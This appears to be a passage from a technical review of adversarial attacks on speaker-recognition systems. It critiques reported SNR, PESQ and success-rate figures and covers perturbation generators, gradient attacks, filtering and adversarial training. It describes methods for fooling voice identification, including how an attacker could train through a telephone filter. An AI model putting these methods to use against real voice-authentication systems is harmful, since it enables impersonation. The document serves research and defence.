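| Universal perturbation, TIMIT | 49.87 dB | 3.00 | 99.7 dB |
| Universal perturbation, LibriSpeech | 31.15 dB | 2.33 | 62.3 dB |

The 99.7 dB figure can't be right, because it would make the speech almost 100,000 times as large in amplitude as the perturbation. 16-bit audio has only 32,768 steps between silence and the loudest sample, so the perturbation would average less than one step, and saving the file would erase most or all of it. Chen and colleagues save their attacked recordings as 16-bit audio before testing them, to rule out perturbations that are lost on saving. Li and colleagues also describe this perturbation as noticeable. The formula in the universal paper is therefore probably a misprint, and the code computed something else.

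The 57.2 dB figure is harder to judge, but one piece of evidence favours the lower reading, 28.6 dB. During training, Li and colleagues penalized the attacker network for large perturbations but ignored any change to a sample smaller than 0.01. If they scaled the samples to between −1 and 1, as is common, and the speech had an average level of about 0.1, the perturbation at a true 57.2 dB would average 0.00014, and the penalty would almost never apply. Yet when they doubled the weight of the penalty, in a version without the phoneme term, the SER fell from 96.5% to 86.7%, which suggests that the penalty did apply. At 28.6 dB the perturbation would average about 0.004, and its peaks could easily exceed 0.01. This argument depends on the assumed scale, and two training runs can also differ by chance.

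PESQ, the sound-quality score, suggests the opposite. It estimates how listeners would rate degraded speech and has a top score of about 4.5. In Chen and colleagues' tests on LibriSpeech recordings, one attack with an SNR of 52.99 dB had a PESQ of 4.24, and another with 28.53 dB had 2.23. Those pairs suggest that a PESQ of 4.20 corresponds to an SNR above 50 dB. But PESQ also ignores some frequencies, and most of the energy the attacker network added is at those frequencies.

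The same comparison also fails to reconcile the figures for the universal perturbations. A PESQ of 3.00 falls between two of Chen and colleagues' attacks, at 32.77 and 42.14 dB, both well below the 49.87 dB reported for TIMIT. The LibriSpeech figure of 31.15 dB fits their results fairly well without correction, so no single correction makes both corpora agree. Differences in the type of noise and in the PESQ settings could explain some of the gap.

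The published papers don't show which formula the code used. Rows within one of these papers are still comparable, because doubling or halving every value leaves their order unchanged, but comparisons with other work are unreliable. For example, Wang and colleagues compare their 36.71 dB with Li and colleagues' 44.13 dB for a universal perturbation on TIMIT and conclude that theirs is slightly worse on this measure. If Li and colleagues' code doubled the values, as the formula in their other paper does, the comparable figure would be 22.1 dB, and Wang and colleagues' perturbation would be much weaker.

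### PESQ and the frequencies it ignores

Two noises of equal power lower a recording's SNR equally, even if one is easier to hear. Listeners notice a hiss between words more easily than the same hiss under a loud vowel, and they are more sensitive to some frequencies than to others. PESQ (Perceptual Evaluation of Speech Quality) is meant to account for these differences. It aligns the original and altered recordings in time, estimates how loud each frequency in them would seem to a listener, and turns the differences between the two into a score.

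The International Telecommunication Union standardized PESQ for testing telephone networks and speech codecs. The original, narrow-band version covers roughly the telephone range, 300 to 3,400 Hz. A later wide-band version covers about 50 to 7,000 Hz. TIMIT and LibriSpeech recordings have 16,000 samples a second, so they can contain sound up to 8,000 Hz. Narrow-band PESQ therefore leaves out more than half of the range that SincNet receives, and the wide-band version largely leaves out the top 1,000 Hz.

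Li and colleagues measured where the attacker network's perturbations lay and found some energy at all frequencies, but by far the most between 7,000 and 8,000 Hz. A perturbation there can be fairly strong and still leave PESQ above 4, whichever version of PESQ the researchers ran. That would explain how the attack could have a PESQ of 4.20 with an SNR of only 28.6 dB. It would also make the 4.20 weak evidence that people can't hear the attack, since many adults hear well at 7,500 Hz. In a longer 2021 version of the study, which added LibriSpeech, Li and colleagues again found that high-frequency attacks worked better than low-frequency ones.

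Papers often omit which version of PESQ they used. Li and colleagues name the open-source program that produced their PESQ scores for the universal perturbations, but not the mode they ran it in. Their two papers also give different ranges for PESQ, 0.5 to 4.5 in one and −0.5 to 4.5 in the other. *FoolHD* gives 1 to 5. Some of this may be loose wording, but PESQ's raw score and the versions converted to a listener's rating scale have different ranges, so a 3.0 in one paper may not equal a 3.0 in another.

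An average PESQ can also hide which recordings fooled the model. If half the recordings sounded perfect but failed and the other half sounded bad but succeeded, the averages would make the attack look moderately successful and moderately clean. *Interpretable Spectrum Transformation Attacks to Speaker Recognition* (2023) avoids this problem by counting only the successful recordings in each PESQ range. It also reports the error rate and targeted success rate side by side for attacks at similar SNRs, about 33.5 dB, which is fairer than comparing attacks with different noise levels.

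### What listening tests add

Jati and colleagues acknowledge that human ratings can be more accurate than PESQ, but they used PESQ because of time and cost. When they limited the change to any sample to 0.0005, their attacks still caused errors and the average PESQ stayed above 4.0. Only a listening test could show whether people can hear those changes.

Lan and colleagues consider listening tests, such as the ABX test, the most direct measure of whether people can notice a perturbation. In an ABX test, a listener hears recordings A and B, then X, a copy of one of them, and says which one it matches. Someone who hears no difference will be right about half the time. A result near 50% means little without enough trials, because even with 100 independent trials the margin of error is about ten percentage points.

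ABX tests whether people notice any difference between recordings. In the listening test for FAKEBOB, people instead judged whether two recordings came from the same speaker. A recording with a faint hiss could fail the first test and pass the second, since listeners would hear the hiss and still recognize the speaker. Which test matters depends on the attack. An attacker who plays a recording in an occupied room has to worry about people hearing the hiss, whereas one who sends a file to an automated phone service may not have a human listener.

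Verbal descriptions of sound quality in attack papers need the same care. Li and colleagues call the noise from one universal perturbation "noticeable but not intrusive" based on its PESQ score of 3.00. In another paper, they infer from SNR and PESQ that the attacker network's perturbations are imperceptible. Neither paper reports a listening test.

### How precise is a rate from 1,386 sentences?

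The test set of the TIMIT split has 1,386 sentences in Li and colleagues' papers (1,385 in their conference slides), so each sentence accounts for 0.07 of a percentage point. A difference of a few tenths of a point therefore represents only a few sentences and can easily arise by chance.

If the sentences were independent, the usual 95% confidence interval for a success rate p from n sentences would be

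p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p) / n).

For an SER of 97.0% and 1,386 sentences, the square root is 0.0046 and the interval is 97.0% ± 0.9 points, or about 96.1% to 97.9%. This formula is unreliable for rates very close to 100%. At exactly 100% it gives an interval of zero width, as if failure were impossible. The Wilson interval is a standard alternative that avoids this problem, and for the attacker network's 99.2% it gives 98.6% to 99.6%. When an attack never fails in testing, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, which is 0.22% for 1,386 sentences.

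But the sentences aren't independent. Each speaker contributes three, all in the same voice and probably from the same session. If the model separates Ana from everyone else by a wide margin, an attack may well fail on all three of her sentences. The project page for the attacker network has all three sentences for three of the speakers, and for each speaker the model gave the same wrong name all three times. Nine sentences are too few to measure how closely a speaker's results agree, and all nine attacks succeeded, but the results suggest that a second sentence from Ana adds less information than a first sentence from Ben.

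Statisticians handle this with a design effect. With m sentences per speaker and a correlation of ρ between the results for one speaker's sentences, the effective number of sentences is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

A correlation of 0.5 between the outcomes of a speaker's three sentences halves the effective number of observations to 693 and widens the interval around 97.0% from ±0.9 to ±1.3 points. If a speaker's three sentences always succeeded or failed together, the test would have 462 effective observations, one per speaker, and the interval would be ±1.6 points.

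The ten-speaker LibriSpeech set loses much more precision, because each speaker has 100 recordings. Even a correlation of 0.05 reduces its 1,000 recordings to the equivalent of 168 independent ones. A success rate of 80% would then have an interval of ±6.0 points instead of ±2.5. Narrowing that interval much would require more speakers, because more recordings from the same ten would barely help.

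Researchers can avoid estimating ρ by resampling speakers. They draw 462 speakers at random from the original 462, allowing repeats, take all the sentences from each speaker drawn, and compute the success rate. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results is the confidence interval. This method needs the outcome for every sentence, which a published percentage doesn't provide.

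None of these intervals covers variation in the attack itself. Li and colleagues produced six universal perturbations from one trained generator, and their SERs on the same TIMIT sentences ranged from 94.5% to 98.3%, a wider spread than the sentence-level interval suggests. Success varied even more with the choice of target: the attacker network's PTR was 91.4% for the easiest of five targets and 57.6% for the hardest. If those five are a random sample of TIMIT speakers, the 95% interval for the average target runs from about 51% to 93%, however many sentences the test includes.

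## Trained perturbation generators tested on both corpora

Computing a perturbation for a single recording can take many steps. An attacker can do most of that work in advance by training a neural network, called a generator, to output a perturbation in one pass. Li and colleagues published two such generators in 2020, both aimed at SincNet and using its 2018 test splits. The first produces universal perturbations, which do not depend on the recording, and they tested it on TIMIT and LibriSpeech. The second adapts its perturbation to each recording, and its 2020 results cover only TIMIT.

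### How the universal generator works

The idea comes from image recognition. In 2017 Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues showed that one small pattern, added to images, could make a classifier mislabel most of them. Hayes and Danezis then trained a network to produce such patterns, and Li and colleagues adapted that approach to speech.

The generator starts from 100 random numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution. Its layers expand these into 3,200 numbers, which is 200 milliseconds of sound. Different random numbers give a different perturbation, so one trained generator can supply many. Test sentences are longer than 200 milliseconds, so the attacker repeats the perturbation end to end, 15 times for a three-second sentence, and cuts off any excess.

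SincNet also works in chunks of 200 milliseconds, with a new chunk starting every 10 milliseconds. Each chunk therefore contains exactly one full cycle of the pattern, starting from one of 20 points in the cycle. This suits an attack on a model that averages over chunks, because the pattern affects every chunk in much the same way. During training, the pattern apparently always began at the start of the speech slice. If so, 19 of the 20 alignments were new at test time, and the attack's success suggests that alignment matters little.

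Training maximizes

R − λD,

where R measures success, D measures distortion and λ sets the balance between them. For a non-targeted attack on a recording by speaker y,

R = min(max_{j≠y} p_j − p_y, T).

Here p_j is SincNet's score for speaker j before the softmax, the step that turns scores into probabilities. Suppose a chunk of Ana's speech scores 12 for Ana, 9 for Ben and 4 for Carla. Then R is 9 − 12 = −3. If the perturbation changes Ana's score to 7 and Ben's to 10, R becomes 3 and SincNet identifies the speaker as Ben. Training continues to increase R until it reaches T, which Li and colleagues set at 10. After that, only a quieter perturbation improves the generator's result on this chunk.

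For a targeted attack, R is the target's score minus the highest other score, and T is 0. Training therefore stops increasing R once the two scores are equal, which leaves no margin for new sentences. The paper describes D as the signal-to-noise ratio, but in practice training reduces the perturbation's Euclidean norm.

SincNet's parameters stay fixed. The attacker needs them while training the generator, to calculate how each change in the perturbation affects the scores, but not during the attack. Li and colleagues call this "semi-white".

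### Non-targeted results

The generator was trained on SincNet's training sentences and tested on its test sentences. The perturbations therefore had to work on new sentences, though by the same speakers.

| Corpus | λ | SER | Reported SNR | PESQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIMIT | 500 | 97.5% | 44.13 dB | 2.13 |
| TIMIT | 1,000 | 94.9% | 46.76 dB | 2.40 |
| TIMIT | 1,500 | 97.0% | 49.87 dB | 3.00 |
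| TIMIT | 2,000 | 93.9% | 49.77 dB | 2.92 |
| TIMIT | 2,500 | 92.4% | 50.49 dB | 2.79 |
| LibriSpeech | 1,500 | 99.7% | 28.87 dB | 2.09 |
| LibriSpeech | 2,000 | 97.0% | 30.62 dB | 2.22 |
| LibriSpeech | 2,500 | 96.3% | 31.15 dB | 2.33 |
| LibriSpeech | 3,000 | 93.7% | 32.72 dB | 2.45 |
| LibriSpeech | 3,500 | 94.7% | 33.68 dB | 2.54 |

A larger λ should give a quieter perturbation and a lower success rate, but the results in the table fit this pattern only roughly. On TIMIT, raising λ from 1,000 to 1,500 improved all three measures, which a trade-off alone can't explain. Results probably vary by a few points between training runs by chance. The paper's headline result, 97.0% with a PESQ of 3.00, is the most favourable of five TIMIT settings, and Li and colleagues describe no separate set of sentences for choosing λ. Another run at the same setting might well do slightly worse.

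They also checked whether one generator can produce many perturbations. They mixed two vectors of 100 random numbers in different proportions and tested the six resulting perturbations, which had error rates from 94.5% to 98.3%. The even mixtures did somewhat worse and were also slightly quieter, with SNRs up to 50.5 dB against about 49.5 dB for the unmixed inputs. This is probably because a 60:40 mixture of two independent random vectors is typically only 72% as long as either one, so the generator received a smaller input than it was trained on.

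The six perturbations can't be identical, since their SNRs differ, but they could be variations on one pattern. Generators sometimes learn to ignore most of their random input, which would also give six similar success rates. Comparing the waveforms would show whether this happened, but the paper doesn't report a comparison.

### The random-noise control

As a control, Li and colleagues tested random Gaussian noise at five strengths. They also trained generators for patterns of 400 and 600 milliseconds. At the same SNR, the generated perturbations usually caused more errors than random noise. The advantage was larger at equal PESQ scores above about 2.5, because random noise rarely scores that high.

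Longer patterns brought no benefit. All three lengths did about equally well below 50 dB, and the shorter ones did better above that. Above 52 dB, the 600-millisecond pattern could do worse than random noise. Li and colleagues trained every generator for the same number of rounds, and they suggest that longer patterns are harder to learn.

The control shows that the generator learned something useful, but Gaussian noise is a weak comparison. It spreads its power evenly over all frequencies and never repeats, whereas the generated pattern repeats five times a second and may concentrate its power where SincNet is sensitive. A stricter control would change the waveform by scrambling the pattern's phases, but keep its repetition and the power at each frequency. If the scrambled pattern worked just as well, the generator would have learned little more than which frequencies to fill with noise.

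### Targeted results

For the targeted attacks, Li and colleagues trained a generator for each of five targets per corpus.

| TIMIT target | PTR | LibriSpeech target | PTR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.1% | 0 | 64.5% |
| 100 | 98.4% | 500 | 40.8% |
| 200 | 98.0% | 1000 | 64.9% |
| 300 | 93.9% | 1500 | 54.9% |
| 400 | 96.6% | 2000 | 95.5% |
| **Mean** | **97.2%** | **Mean** | **64.1%** |

All of these rates are more than 400 times the chance level. A single 200-millisecond pattern can make SincNet classify almost any of TIMIT's 462 speakers as speaker 0. The added noise is audible, with an average PESQ of 2.48 on TIMIT and 2.11 on LibriSpeech. Li and colleagues describe the TIMIT noise as noticeable and a little intrusive.

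The paper describes the targets as randomly selected, but their labels are evenly spaced. This is a problem only if the numbering is related to something that affects the voices, such as where the speakers come from.

Five targets are few when the results vary this much. The LibriSpeech rates have a standard deviation of 20.1 points. With five values, the 95% interval for the mean is

64.1 ± 2.78 × 20.1/√5 = 64.1 ± 24.9,

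or roughly 39% to 89%. The same calculation for TIMIT gives about 95% to 100%. The corpora do seem to differ, but the gap between their means could plausibly be anywhere from 8 to 58 points. These intervals also assume that the rates are roughly bell-shaped, which five numbers can't confirm.

### Does the number of speakers explain the gap?

Li and colleagues attribute the lower LibriSpeech rate to its longer list of speakers, 2,484 compared with 462 for TIMIT. This is a reasonable partial explanation, because the target has to outscore every other speaker, and the highest of 2,483 rival scores will usually be higher than the highest of 461.

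The difference may be modest, though. If rival scores were independent and normally distributed, the best of 461 would be about 3.0 standard deviations above the average and the best of 2,483 about 3.5. If the target's lead over its best rival also varied between sentences by about one standard deviation, the extra half a deviation would lower a 97% success rate to about 92%, far above 64%. Real scores aren't independent, so this is only a rough guide.

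The non-targeted results fit this explanation less well. A longer list of speakers should make non-targeted attacks easier, because it's more likely to include someone who sounds like the true speaker. But the generator reached the same SER of 97.0% at an SNR of 49.87 dB on TIMIT and 30.62 dB on LibriSpeech, so it needed a much stronger perturbation relative to the speech on LibriSpeech. Something besides the number of speakers makes the LibriSpeech model harder to attack.

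Several factors could explain the difference between the corpora. LibriSpeech volunteers used their own microphones in their own rooms, so the model trained on their recordings may have learned to tolerate background noise that is absent from TIMIT's booth recordings. The LibriSpeech model was also more accurate on clean speech. Finally, training penalizes the perturbation's absolute size, while SNR measures its size relative to the speech, so quieter recordings would have a lower SNR even with an identical perturbation.

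The targeted experiments also used different values of λ, 3,000 for TIMIT and 2,000 for LibriSpeech. The lower value allows more noise, and the LibriSpeech perturbations were noisier, at 29.94 dB compared with 48.53 dB for TIMIT. If anything, this should have helped the LibriSpeech attack. The two λ values can't be compared much further, because each weighs distortion against the scores of a different network, and those scores may be on different scales.

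Success rates also differ more between targets within LibriSpeech than between the two corpora. Target 2000 had a rate of 95.5% and target 500 had 40.8%, with the same number of rival speakers. Success also depends heavily on the target in quite different attacks. *Multi-Target Backdoor Attacks Against Speaker Recognition* (2025) planted triggers in a model's training data, each meant to make the model identify a different speaker. With 50 targets, average success was at most 69%, but most attacks had at least one target above 90%.

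A direct test would train SincNet on 462 randomly chosen LibriSpeech speakers, with the same 12 to 15 seconds of speech each, and repeat the attack with λ adjusted so that the noise matches that of the original LibriSpeech experiment. Both the short and the full list should include the same targets, so that differences between targets do not affect the comparison. If the average PTR rose to around 97%, the number of speakers would be enough to explain the difference. If it stayed near 64%, the cause would lie in the recordings or the model. If targets vary as much as these five, estimating the average to within 10 points would take about 18 targets per model. Repeating the random draw of 462 speakers would guard against an unusual list.

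Another version of the test needs no new training. The researcher keeps the full model and the existing perturbations but removes 2,022 of the non-target speakers from the output before picking the highest-scoring speaker. This measures only the effect of having fewer competing speakers, not how training on a longer list of speakers changes the network.

### A generator that adapts to each recording

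The second generator, which Li and colleagues call a speaker recognition attacker, takes the speech itself as input and outputs a perturbation to add to it. It's very small, with five convolutional blocks of 32 channels. Each filter combines three samples spaced at most five apart. If each block contains one such filter layer, every output sample depends on only 23 input samples, or 1.4 milliseconds of sound. That is too short to identify the word being spoken, and probably the speaker, so the network can adapt the perturbation only to very local features of each recording.

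Training minimizes three terms:

L = L_spk + λ_phn L_phn + λ_norm L_norm.

L_spk is the true speaker's pre-softmax score minus the highest score of any other speaker, and it is set to zero once the true speaker no longer ranks first. Li and colleagues used pre-softmax scores because the softmax probabilities of a well-trained model pass back almost no gradient. L_norm is meant to penalize large changes to the waveform, but the printed formula penalizes only downward changes, presumably because an absolute-value sign is missing.

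L_phn is the unusual part. A second frozen network estimates which phoneme, or speech sound, is present at each moment. L_phn compares its estimates p for the original speech with its estimates p′ for the perturbed speech using the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL(p‖p′) = Σ p log(p/p′),

which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. The term pushes the attacker towards changes that leave the words recognizable. The phoneme network itself is mediocre, with 26.4% of its frames wrong, but it only has to respond consistently to both versions.

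| λ_phn | λ_norm | SER | Reported SNR | PESQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 99.7% | 18.56 dB | 1.09 |
| 0 | 1,000 | 96.5% | 56.39 dB | 3.72 |
| 0 | 2,000 | 86.7% | 57.79 dB | 3.61 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 99.2% | 57.20 dB | 4.20 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 93.9% | 58.00 dB | 4.25 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 90.5% | 59.01 dB | 4.28 |

Adding the phoneme term with a weight of 1 raised the SER from 96.5% to 99.2% and improved both quality measures. Li and colleagues conclude that the term helps the attack as well as the sound. This is surprising, because an extra constraint normally makes an attack less successful. The term may have steered training towards a better solution, or the run without it may have scored low by chance. Repeating each setting a few times would show which. Raising the weight further lowered the success rate and slightly improved the sound, as expected.

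The attack takes 0.042 seconds per second of speech on an ordinary desktop processor, or about an eighth of a second for a three-second sentence. That is fast enough for an attacker to alter a voice as the person speaks, ignoring any delay in handling the audio.

Targeted attacks were much less reliable, with an average PTR of 72.1% on TIMIT. The universal generator reached 97.2%, even though a perturbation that can adapt to the speech should do at least as well as one that can't. The likely reason is that the universal perturbations were louder, with an average PESQ of 2.48 compared with 3.48 for the adaptive ones. The papers' printed SNR formulas differ, so their SNR figures can't be used to check this. The adaptive network may also have been limited by processing only 1.4 milliseconds of speech at a time, while the universal generator could produce its whole 200-millisecond pattern at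 once.

Both papers used targets 0, 100, 200, 300 and 400 on TIMIT, against the same released model:

| Target | Universal PTR | Adaptive PTR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.1% | 91.4% |
| 100 | 98.4% | 89.3% |
| 200 | 98.0% | 63.3% |
| 300 | 93.9% | 58.7% |
| 400 | 96.6% | 57.6% |

The two attacks rank the five targets in the same order, except that the last two are swapped. Two unrelated rankings would agree this closely about 4% of the time. SincNet may be more likely to identify a damaged recording as some speakers than as others, whatever the attack. If so, a study's choice of targets could make its attack look better or worse, and comparisons between attacks should use the same targets.

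### The energy between 7 and 8 kHz

Li and colleagues took the adaptive attacker's energy peak between 7,000 and 8,000 Hz as a sign that high frequencies strongly affect speaker recognition. In the 2021 journal version, they note that the advantage of high-frequency attacks is contrary to earlier findings on images.

The peak may have causes other than SincNet's sensitivity. The measured perturbations came from the version with the phoneme term. Phonemes depend mostly on lower frequencies, so this term may have shifted the energy to higher ones. The attacker's size could also matter. A network that processes 1.4 milliseconds at a time can't separate frequencies less than about 700 Hz apart, which limits its precision at the low frequencies where SincNet's filters cluster. Measuring the spectrum again without the phoneme term, and with a larger attacker, would test both explanations.

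PESQ is a poor measure of this attack because it is largely insensitive to that band. In January 2024, ITU deleted the standard for PESQ's wide-band version, *Wideband extension to Recommendation P.862 for the assessment of wideband telephone networks* (2007), and the other PESQ standards as out of date. It directs users to a successor, P.863.

The attack would probably also be weaker over a telephone, although Li and colleagues didn't test this. *On the Exploitability of Audio Machine Learning Pipelines to Surreptitious Adversarial Examples* (Travers, Licollari and colleagues, 2021) puts the practical upper limit at about 7,000 Hz for audio sampled at 16,000 Hz and 3,500 Hz for audio sampled at 8,000 Hz. Either limit would remove most of the peak.

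Their experiment supports this for a different attack. They used the 2,484-speaker LibriSpeech split and a network that reads spectrograms, which are pictures of how a sound's frequencies change over time. The attack altered 150 recordings by trial and error, changing only frequencies between 7,000 and 8,000 Hz. After 1,000 rounds, the network identified 31.3% of the recordings correctly. A filter that removed sound above 7,000 Hz raised this to 79.3%, and one set at 6,500 Hz raised it to 92%. The lower cut-off probably did better because filters weaken sound gradually around the cut-off, so some of the perturbation got through the 7,000 Hz filter.

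That attack was confined to the band that the filter removed, so it was the most favourable case for filtering. In their 2022 study of defences, Chen and colleagues tried a low-pass filter against attacks with no such restriction, on the ten-speaker LibriSpeech set. With the filter, the model still got 0.0% of the recordings right against attacks that take many small steps along the gradient, but its accuracy against FAKEBOB rose from 19.8% to 54.3%. Chen and colleagues think this is because the attacks differ in strength. FAKEBOB stops soon after the decision changes, so a small disturbance can change it back, whereas the stronger attacks continue well past that point.

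Li and colleagues' adaptive attacker falls between these cases. Most of its energy is in the vulnerable band, but it uses every frequency, and its training does not reward going far past the decision boundary. A telephone line would probably stop a good share of the published perturbations. It would hinder an attacker who knew about it much less, because a low-pass filter is differentiable and the attacker could include one during training. In their conference slides, Li and colleagues ask whether a recognizer that concentrates on low frequencies would be more robust, and leave the question for future work.

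### A later generator with self-attention

Wang and colleagues attacked the same TIMIT model with a larger generator. The generator encodes a recording, uses self-attention to relate its distant parts, and decodes the result into a perturbed version. They also added random noise inside the network to vary its outputs. The training loss combines the distance between the two waveforms, the divergence between SincNet's scores for them, and the true speaker's lead in score over other speakers.

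Wang and colleagues' best success rate was 99.83%, about 0.6 points (roughly nine sentences) above the 99.2% SER of Li and colleagues' adaptive attacker. This is the right comparison because both attacks adapt to each recording. Wang and colleagues cite the adaptive attacker but compare their result only with the 97.50% of Li and colleagues' universal generator, which has to use one pattern for every recording. They therefore report a lead of more than two points.

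Even those nine sentences mean little, because both rates are close to what guessing would give. At that level, attacks are better compared by how little noise they need, and Wang and colleagues have no clear advantage there. Their perturbation's SNR of 36.71 dB lies between the two possible readings of the adaptive attacker's figure, 28.6 and 57.20 dB. They report no PESQ and judge audibility by comparing pictures of the sound, so the two attacks can't be compared on PESQ either.

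Wang and colleagues' results for different loss weights are also odd, because penalizing the size of the change barely affected the SNR. It was 37.21 dB with no penalty, 37.22 dB with the waveform-distance term added, and 37.20 dB when that term had a weight of 100 alongside the others. By contrast, the SNR of Li and colleagues' attacker fell to 18.56 dB when they removed its penalties. Something other than the distance term, perhaps the generator's design, must have been limiting the noise in Wang and colleagues' system.

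They describe the attack as "gray-box" because it learns from SincNet's responses to queries. But the loss uses SincNet's scores before the softmax, which few services would return, and training a generator on such a loss ordinarily requires gradients through the victim model. The attacker therefore probably needs about as much access as Li and colleagues did. Each perturbation takes 0.7 seconds to produce.

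### From one victim model to several

Later studies trained generators with other designs and goals. Yao, Liang and colleagues (2022), in *Symmetric Saliency-based Adversarial Attack To Speaker Identification*, added a second output that estimates how much each sample matters to the victim model's decision, so the attack can concentrate on the important parts. *A Study of the Removability of Speaker-Adversarial Perturbations* (2025) reuses that design and trains it together with a second network meant to remove the perturbation. The attack lowers the cosine similarity between the original and perturbed speech, so it doesn't need a fixed list of speakers.

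Li and colleagues tested both of their generators only on the model each was trained against, and they list transfer to other models as future work in their paper on the adaptive attacker. Later evidence suggests that universal perturbations transfer poorly unless the attacker trains them to transfer. In *DUAP*, Sun, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested several universal perturbations on a task with 81 enrolled speakers, where random guessing would pick the target speaker 1.2% of the time. One by Xie and colleagues made ECAPA-TDNN identify the target speaker in 73.4% of recordings, but it succeeded in 3.6% on a WavLM system and in none on HuBERT, another large speech network.

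Sun and colleagues' own perturbation, optimized on 500 LibriSpeech clips, did far better. They trained it against three speaker models at once and rescaled each model's loss so that none dominated. When it was added to the recordings, those three models and two others not used in training output the target every time, and an i-vector system did so for 99.9% of recordings.

The perturbation was also extremely loud, with about five times the power of the speech (an SNR of −6.96 dB, compared with 11.89 dB for Xie and colleagues' version). An automatic estimate put its sound quality at 1.63 out of 5. The perturbation was this loud partly because it also had to stop a speech recognizer from transcribing the words, which takes more noise than changing the speaker. Loudness alone doesn't explain the transfer, because a still louder perturbation designed only to disrupt transcription, at −21.83 dB,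 never produced the target speaker. But loudness may have made the training across several models much more effective, so a fair comparison with the earlier attacks would need all of them at the same SNR.

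## Attacks computed for each recording on subsets of LibriSpeech

In the more common experimental design, the attacker computes a separate perturbation for each recording from the victim model's gradients, without using a generator. The experimenter usually sets a limit, ε, on how much any audio sample may change, and counts how many recordings the attacker can get misidentified within that limit. Most of the experiments below use the LibriSpeech sets with 251 or 10 speakers.

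### One step and many steps

The fast gradient sign method takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L).

L is the loss, which rises as the model becomes less sure of the true speaker, and ∇L is the rate at which L rises with each sample of the waveform. The sign function keeps only the direction, so every sample moves up or down by exactly ε. If moving each of the 48,000 samples in a three-second recording by 0.002 raises Ben's score relative to Ana's by only 0.0002, together they raise it by 9.6 points.

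Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats this with a smaller step α and recomputes the gradient each time:

xᵢ₊₁ = clip(xᵢ + α · sign(∇L(xᵢ))).

The clip operation pulls back any sample that has moved more than ε from its original value.

The Carlini–Wagner method looks for the smallest perturbation that works, usually without a fixed limit. It minimizes

‖δ‖ + c · max(0, s_true − s_other + κ),

where s_true is the true speaker's score, s_other is the highest score of anyone else, and κ is the lead the attacker wants the wrong speaker to have. The constant c sets how much success matters relative to size.

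In *AS2T*, Chen and colleagues show how much the number of steps matters. They attacked an ECAPA-TDNN system that had ten LibriSpeech speakers enrolled, changing each sample by at most 0.002. The single-step attack moved each sample by the full 0.002, while the other attacks used steps of 0.0004.

| Steps | Most a sample can move | Any wrong speaker | Random target | Least similar target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
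| 1 | 0.0020 | 28.2% | 23.3% | 4.9% |
| 2 | 0.0008 | 90.8% | 81.9% | 75.2% |
| 3 | 0.0012 | 99.9% | 97.8% | 94.8% |
| 4 | 0.0016 | 100% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| 5 | 0.0020 | 100% | 100% | 99.9% |

Two small steps did far better than one large step, even though they could use less than half of the allowed change. This is probably because the gradient describes the model only near the starting point, so a long step moves many samples the wrong way. Jati and colleagues saw something similar on their 251-speaker model, whose accuracy against the one-step attack rose at first as they raised the limit on the change.

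More steps also widen the wrong speaker's lead over the true one. In their 2022 study of defences, Chen and colleagues attacked an i-vector system with ten speakers. The wrong speaker led by an average of 1.7 points after one step, 46 after ten and 67 after a hundred. Between ten and a hundred steps, the signal-to-noise ratio fell only slightly, from 32.8 to 31.3 dB. An attack counts as a success with either a 1.7-point or a 67-point lead, but a defence can undo the smaller lead much more easily.

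The choice of loss also matters, especially in open-set identification, where the system can reject a recording as matching no enrolled speaker. *AS2T* tested attacks meant to make the system mistake one enrolled speaker for another. In the open-set test, five steps with a loss that only lowered the true speaker's score never succeeded, because the system rejected the recordings. The same loss had a 99.7% success rate in closed-set identification. A loss that also pushed another speaker's score above the threshold succeeded every time in the open-set test.

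### What a limit of 0.002 means

These studies scale the waveform to between −1 and 1, so a limit of 0.002 is about 66 quantization levels in 16-bit audio. Jati and colleagues chose this limit because it gives an SNR of about 30 dB. Dividing the limit by four, to 0.0005, should raise the SNR by 20 log₁₀ 4, or 12 dB. They found an SNR of around 40 dB at that limit, roughly as expected, and a 100-step attack still reduced the model's accuracy to zero.

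Listeners may notice a perturbation even when the change to each sample is limited. For *AS2T*, Chen and colleagues asked people whether two recordings came from the same speaker. At a limit of 0.001, 42.1% answered "same" for a perturbed recording paired with an ordinary one, close to the 45.2% for two ordinary recordings. More people answered "different" as the limit rose to 0.01 and 0.05. Chen and colleagues didn't test 0.002, the limit they used in most of their experiments. As in the FAKEBOB listening test, people were asked about the speaker's identity, not whether they heard noise.

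Rounding to 16 bits when a file is saved can also erase very small perturbations. Jati and colleagues' Carlini–Wagner attack had an SNR of about 75 dB. Judging by the SNR of their one-step attack, such a perturbation would average about a third of one 16-bit step, so saving the file could erase much of it. Chen and colleagues' defence study saved the files before testing them. Its Carlini–Wagner perturbations were much stronger, at 53 dB, but with κ set to zero the model still identified 6.5% of the attacked recordings correctly, probably because rounding had pushed a few recordings back across the decision boundary. Raising κ to 2 reduced this to zero.

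### The 251-speaker test and adversarial training

Jati and colleagues attacked a small convolutional network that takes spectrograms as input. They made the conversion from waveform to spectrogram part of the differentiable model so they could perturb the waveform directly. Most earlier work had perturbed only the features. All their attacks were white-box and non-targeted.

They also tried three ways of training a more robust model. Adversarial training attacks the model as it learns, and looks for parameters θ that do well against the worst perturbation within the limit:

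min over θ of the average of [max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y, θ)],

where y is the true speaker. In practice half of each training batch was clean and half was attacked, with either one step or ten. The remaining method penalized the network when a small change in the input changed its output too much.

| Training | Clean accuracy | One step | Carlini–Wagner, limited | PGD, 100 steps | Carlini–Wagner, unlimited |
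|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94% | 25% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| One-step adversarial | 82% | 20% | 9% | 0% | 0% |
| Smoothness penalty | 96% | 44% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Ten-step adversarial | 92% | 73% | 58% | 43% | 9% |

Only ten-step adversarial training helped against the 100-step attack, which still succeeded on more than half of the recordings. Adding steps beyond ten lowered the accuracy of the model trained this way only slightly, from about 48% with ten steps to 45% with twenty and 43% with a hundred. Jati and colleagues think that twenty or thirty steps are enough to reach the edge of the permitted range.

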